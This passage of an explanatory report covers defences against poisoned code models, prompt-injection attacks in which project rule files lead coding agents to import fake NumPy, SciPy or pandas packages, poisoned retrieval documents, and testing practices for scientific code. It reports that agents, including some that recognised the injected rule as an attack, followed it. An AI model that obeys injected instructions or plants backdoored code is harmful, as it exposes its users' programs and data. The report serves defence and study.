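| TrojanPuzzle type, unsafe file paths | 66% | 12% | 8% |
| TrojanPuzzle type, weak password hashing | 68% | 15% | 11% |
| New attack, unsafe file paths | 64% | 7% | 6% |
| New attack, unsafe YAML loading | 41% | 1% | 1% |
| New attack, weak encryption mode | 57% | 7% | 6% |
| New attack, unchecked certificates | 17% | 4% | 4% |

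Fine-pruning was the most effective defence the researchers tried. In every case except weak password hashing, the repaired models wrote insecure code about as often with the trigger as without it. For password hashing, 39% of the triggered prompts produced at least one insecure answer in ten attempts, even with 8% of the neurons pruned.

The repair did not visibly reduce normal performance. The models solved 5.1% to 5.3% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt before the repair and 5.5% to 5.8% after it, and perplexity stayed the same or improved slightly. But these were small, weak models, and pruning could have a larger effect on a more capable one.

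It is also unclear how much the pruning contributed, because no model received the clean fine-tuning alone. Pruning twice as many neurons made little difference, which suggests that the fine-tuning may account for much of the effect. The clean fine-tuning used 3 gigabytes of code, about as much as the original fine-tuning. A developer with that much trustworthy data could have trained on it in the first place, so the method may be most useful to someone who has downloaded a poisoned model and has a clean dataset.

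### Safeguards when the model is in use

A user can also limit the harm from a poisoned model without detecting or repairing it, for example by scanning the code it writes before anyone runs it. In tests on poisoned models, the results depended on the scanner and the payload. As described earlier, static analysis of the output works against plain replacement, COVERT and TrojanPuzzle, but not against CodeBreaker.

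Tran and colleagues describe their attack as robust against static analysis of generated code, and they tested it with the CodeShield scanner. But they counted a completion as a success only if CodeQL flagged it, so running CodeQL with the same rules on the finished program would have caught every successful completion. Using more than one scanner is a sensible precaution, and the results for GPT-5 mini suggest that adding a current language model would help.

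A scanner that misses a disguised payload once will probably miss it again, because a poisoned model keeps writing much the same code. Scanning every suggestion therefore gives less protection than the same number of independent checks would.

Programmers can also review new dependencies, the outside libraries that a program needs. This could reveal a model that promotes one company's library, or a helper function that brings in an unfamiliar package. Such a review would not help in the three cases used to test CodeScan, because Flask already depends on Jinja2, so calling Jinja2 directly adds no new package, and the certificate and server cases change only an argument.

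A third safeguard is to restrict what coding agents can do. An agent could work in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to private files, and need a person's approval to connect to the internet or run a downloaded program. These restrictions should stop the payloads in the agent experiments described earlier, which downloaded and ran a program or sent private data to the attacker. The restrictions would also make the agent less useful, since many legitimate tasks involve installing packages or looking things up online.

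None of the poisoning experiments discussed here measured how much harm dependency reviews or restrictions on agents would prevent. The agent studies by Hu et al. and by Zhan et al. counted how often a model wrote the harmful command, not how often a restricted system would have carried it out. A sandbox protects only the computer the agent works on. If the agent writes an insecure library call into a program, the flaw remains when someone runs that program elsewhere.

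## Maths and scientific libraries

Scientists and engineers who program in Python rarely write their own numerical methods. Most call NumPy, a library for calculating with large arrays of numbers, or SciPy, which adds methods for tasks such as statistics and solving equations. If a code model wrote an incorrect call to one of these libraries, the program could run normally, contain no security flaw and still give a wrong result.

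No public study appears to have poisoned a code model's training data to alter calls to NumPy, SciPy or a similar library. Concern about this risk is therefore an inference, based partly on how often code models use these libraries and partly on attacks that replaced packages or changed calculations without touching training data.

### What the poisoning studies leave open

In the closest published case, which is also the oldest, Schuster and colleagues poisoned GPT-2 to choose too few rounds of password hashing. The attack changed a number in the call, but that number was a security setting, so a security rule could flag it. Tran and colleagues also chose security flaws as their payloads, and Xiao and colleagues did not design FunPoison to produce any particular wrong answer.

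A model could presumably learn wrong numerical calls as well as insecure ones, because the training loss does not distinguish between a physical quantity and a security setting, but nobody has measured how easily. NumPy is so common in public code that planted examples might have to outweigh a very large number of correct ones.

### How often code models use NumPy

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight language models 525 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. They left out every task whose description mentioned a library from its reference solution, so the models had to choose for themselves. All eight models most often used NumPy, pandas (for tables of data) and Matplotlib (for charts).

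Twist and colleagues report that up to 45% of the models' NumPy use was unnecessary, judging by the reference solutions. For 192 (63%) of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use NumPy, models gave answers that did. Those answers could still be correct, since a task can have several good solutions. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks, although more than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads in July 2025.

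Some of this preference comes from the test itself, because the prompt told the models to use an outside library and many BigCodeBench tasks involve calculations or charts. But the preferences were similar when the researchers worded the instruction less strictly. The models also used NumPy in a more open-ended test, where they wrote the first code for a new project. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B imported it in every deep-learning project they started, and several models imported NumPy or pandas for projects that spread work across many computers. All eight models are now old, and newer ones may choose differently.

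Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *ImportSnare*, found even less variety in models' choices in a simpler test. They asked two models, 100 times each, to complete a line that imports a machine-learning package. DeepSeek-V3 chose scikit-learn every time and GPT-4o chose it 98 times. The temperature was zero, but higher temperatures made little difference.

If many generated programs depend on the same few libraries, a recurring error in a popular code model's output could spread to a lot of scientific work. Neither study measured how often this code ends up in real research.

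### Why a wrong number is easy to miss

A programmer will notice a crash but can easily miss a wrong number of a believable size. If the earlier `average` program returned 20.3 degrees instead of 20.1, the result would look normal. Static analysis with security rules would have nothing to flag, and CodeScan, the scanner designed by Yan and colleagues, must be given the name of a vulnerability to look for.

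A unit test can catch the error if someone has worked out the right answer, but researchers often run a calculation because they don't know the answer. An expert may still notice a result that is physically impossible or disagrees with earlier work, but a small error can pass as a genuine finding or ordinary measurement error.

### Replacing a package through project instructions

Coding agents often read a rule file, a list of instructions for a project, and many programmers download these files from other people. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, added instructions to these files, telling agents to replace a real package with a fake one. This is prompt injection, not data poisoning. The fake packages worked like the originals but also printed a harmless message, and the researchers kept them on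 a private server.

In the main tests, five models worked in an agent program called OpenHands. The researchers counted only tasks for which the agent normally imported the real package. On average, the agents imported the fake package in 79% of these tasks. The average fell to 68% when the researchers also required the finished program to run and print the message.

The table shows these results alongside those from the poisoned-documentation experiments by Ye and colleagues, described below. The columns come from different models and tasks, so only differences within a column are informative.

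| Package replaced | Project instructions, average of five models | Poisoned documentation, lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|---|
| NumPy | 70% | 1.5–21% |
| SciPy | 74% | 0–24% |
| Matplotlib | 83% | 3–68% |
| pandas | 86% | 2–38% |

NumPy was the hardest package to replace, even though Wang and colleagues had used it to prepare their instructions. They found that attacks generally worked less well on packages with more downloads. They suggest that models learn popular packages better because those packages appear more often in pretraining data. If so, popular packages might also be somewhat harder to target with poisoned training data. But the comparison covers only five packages, which could differ in other ways.

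Wang and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be more vulnerable, probably because they follow instructions more faithfully. When the researchers reused instructions prepared on another model, GPT-5.3-Codex imported the fake NumPy in 20% of tasks, GPT-5.5 in 39% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 95%. When the target was pandas, GPT-5.5 imported the fake package in 98% of tasks.

The most resistant agent in the study was Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers examined what it did in all 87 NumPy tasks:

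| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Used the fake package | 27 |
| Refused the instruction as suspicious | 16 |
| Tried the fake package, then went back to NumPy when the import failed | 33 |
| Used NumPy without mentioning the instruction | 11 |

The 16 refusals are the clearest evidence of resistance. In some of them, the agent warned the user that the project's instructions looked like an attack. The 33 recoveries are weaker evidence, because the agent had already written the bad import and changed course only when it found that the package was missing. In three of the 27 successful attacks, the agent recognised the instruction as an attack and followed it anyway.

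All the agents ran without asking for human approval, which some users would require. The attack also worked less often on other kinds of task. The agents imported the fake packages 53% of the time on DS-1000, a set of data-science questions, and 19% of the time when they had to change several files in an existing project. The second test had only 43 tasks and involved no numerical libraries.

### Replacing a package through poisoned documentation

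Some coding tools search a collection of documents for relevant pages and add them to the model's prompt. Ye and colleagues placed altered pages in such a collection to make models recommend fake packages. They assumed the models had been trained on clean data, so this experiment also provides no direct evidence about poisoned training data.

For NumPy, the altered pages made up 0.17% of the collection. GPT-4o imported the fake package in 21% of its answers and GPT-4o mini in 19%, while the other four models did so in less than 5%. The SciPy results are less precise because, judging by the reported percentages, the test seems to have had only 17 questions. The highest rate, 24%, would then be four answers.

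The paper's abstract gives success rates of over 50% for popular libraries such as Matplotlib, but that was a best case. The fake Matplotlib appeared in 68% of GPT-4o mini's answers and 3% of GPT-4 Turbo's. The researchers used a different style of fake name for each package, so one can't tell from their results whether NumPy is harder to replace than Matplotlib. The six models date from 2025 or earlier.

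Both studies replaced a whole package, which leaves an unfamiliar name in the program's import lines, whereas a wrong call to the real NumPy would not. The experiments counted imports or printed messages and did not test whether anyone would notice a wrong result.

### Attacks on scientific software

Attackers have tampered with packages that scientists use without involving a code model. PyTorch is a library for machine learning and numerical calculation, and its developers release a test version, called the nightly build, every day. PyTorch (2022) announced that people who installed the nightly build on Linux through pip, Python's package installer, between 25 and 30 December 2022 also received a malicious package called torchtriton.

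PyTorch kept one of its packages on its own server. An attacker uploaded another package with the same name to the main public index, and the installer gave the public one priority, the security company Sophos reported, quoting PyTorch. According to Bitdefender, another security company, the malicious package collected usernames, system settings and private files and sent them to the attacker. The stable version of PyTorch was unaffected. These accounts describe stolen data and do not mention altered calculations.

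SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes malware from 2005 that made engineering and physics programs return wrong results. Someone uploaded its main component to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, nearly ten years ago. At the time of the report, only one product flagged the file as malicious, and with limited confidence.

SentinelOne compared the malware with old software and identified LS-DYNA, PKPM and MOHID as likely targets. Symantec's *Fast16* later confirmed LS-DYNA and added AUTODYN, both of which engineers use to simulate events such as crashes and explosions. PKPM and MOHID remain possible targets. Symantec concluded that the attackers wanted to disrupt simulations of nuclear detonations.

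How the people running the simulations reacted is unknown. Symantec thinks an expert might have noticed inconsistencies. It also found signs that the attackers added support for an older version of the software after adding support for a newer one. One possible reason is that the users had seen strange results and gone back to the older version.

Fast16 shows that a capable attacker once thought it worthwhile to corrupt calculations. But it attacked finished programs on the victims' computers, and the attacker in the PyTorch case put a malicious package on a public index. Neither case is evidence that anyone has poisoned a code model to produce wrong calculations.

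### Pinned and hashed dependencies

A project can pin its dependencies by naming the exact version of each package instead of accepting the newest one. It can also record a cryptographic hash of each package file, so the installer rejects any file that doesn't match.

A hash taken from the real torchtriton would have exposed the attacker's file, even though the two packages had the same name. A version number alone gives less protection because whoever uploads a package chooses its number. Hashes are inconvenient for a nightly build because someone has to record new ones for every update. As with datasets, they don't help if the file was already bad when its hash was recorded.

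The same list can limit which packages a coding agent is able to install. If a person must approve any addition to the list, a fake package should fail to install. Ye and colleagues think a list of approved packages could be effective, but warn that it could make projects even more dependent on a few popular libraries.

Such a restriction is probably more reliable than trying to recognise malicious instructions. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on 100 clean rule files and 100 malicious ones. The detector that caught the most malicious files missed 20% of them and wrongly flagged 34% of the clean ones.

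These measures protect the library but not the program that uses it. NumPy's files have the same hash whether or not a program calls the library correctly, so the program's results need separate tests.

### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test is a unit test whose expected result comes from a hand calculation, a published table or an exact formula. The earlier test of `average` on three readings is an example. A single known-answer test can expose a wrong call that affects every result.

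The expected answer in a test should come from outside the program. If a developer saves the program's own output as the "correct" answer, the test will only detect later changes. The same problem could arise if a code model writes both the program and its tests, because both may contain the same mistake.

Numerical tests also need a tolerance, the largest difference from the expected result that the developer will accept. Computers round most decimal numbers, so in Python `0.1 + 0.2` gives 0.30000000000000004. A test that required exactly 0.3 would fail even though the code is correct. But if the tolerance is much larger than the normal rounding error, the test may pass despite a real mistake.

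Some checks can find errors in a program even when nobody knows the correct answer. For example, if every reading rises by 10, the average should also rise by 10. A program can pass this check and still be wrong, but failing it reveals a problem.

### Comparison with an independent implementation

A developer can also run two separately written programs on the same input and compare the results. This makes it possible to test many random inputs without working out each answer by hand. The following code compares `average` with the `mean` function from Python's standard statistics library:

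```python
import math
import random
from statistics import mean

for _ in range(300):
    readings = [random.uniform(1, 100) for _ in range(20)]
    assert math.isclose(average(readings), mean(readings), rel_tol=1e-9)
```

Each of the 300 tests creates 20 random readings and stops the program if the two averages differ by more than about one part in a billion. A larger difference means that at least one of the programs is wrong, but doesn't show which one.

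The comparison is useful only if the programs don't share a fault. The statistics library also has a faster function, `fmean`, but it adds the numbers with `math.fsum`, as `average` does. An error in `fsum` could therefore make both answers wrong by the same amount, and the test would pass. `mean` is a better choice because it adds the numbers as exact fractions.

Whether a second calculation is an independent check can also depend on which computer runs it. SentinelOne notes that checking a calculation on a separate system would have defeated fast16, but the malware could spread to other computers on the same network, where a second calculation could give the same wrong result. For important work, the check should use different software on a separately managed computer.

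### How many random tests are enough

Suppose a fault affects a share q of inputs, and a developer runs n random tests. The chance that at least one test catches it follows the earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 1% and n = 300, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The chance falls quickly for rarer faults:

| Share of inputs affected | Chance that 300 tests catch the fault | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
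|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | About 3 million |

Whether three million tests are practical depends on how long the program takes to run. If the developer ran them one at a time, they would take 50 minutes at a thousandth of a second each, but more than 340 years if each were an hour-long simulation.

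The formula assumes that the tests are independent, that the comparison detects every wrong answer, and that the test inputs resemble those in real use. The last assumption often fails. The random lists above never contain a missing reading, so even three million of them would not expose a fault in `drop_missing`. Someone whose lists all have missing readings could get a wrong average every time.

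Developers can reduce this problem by taking test inputs from real data and adding unusual cases, such as missing values, very large numbers and lists with a single reading. For a slow simulation, a few carefully chosen cases with known answers may be more useful than as many random tests as there is time to run.
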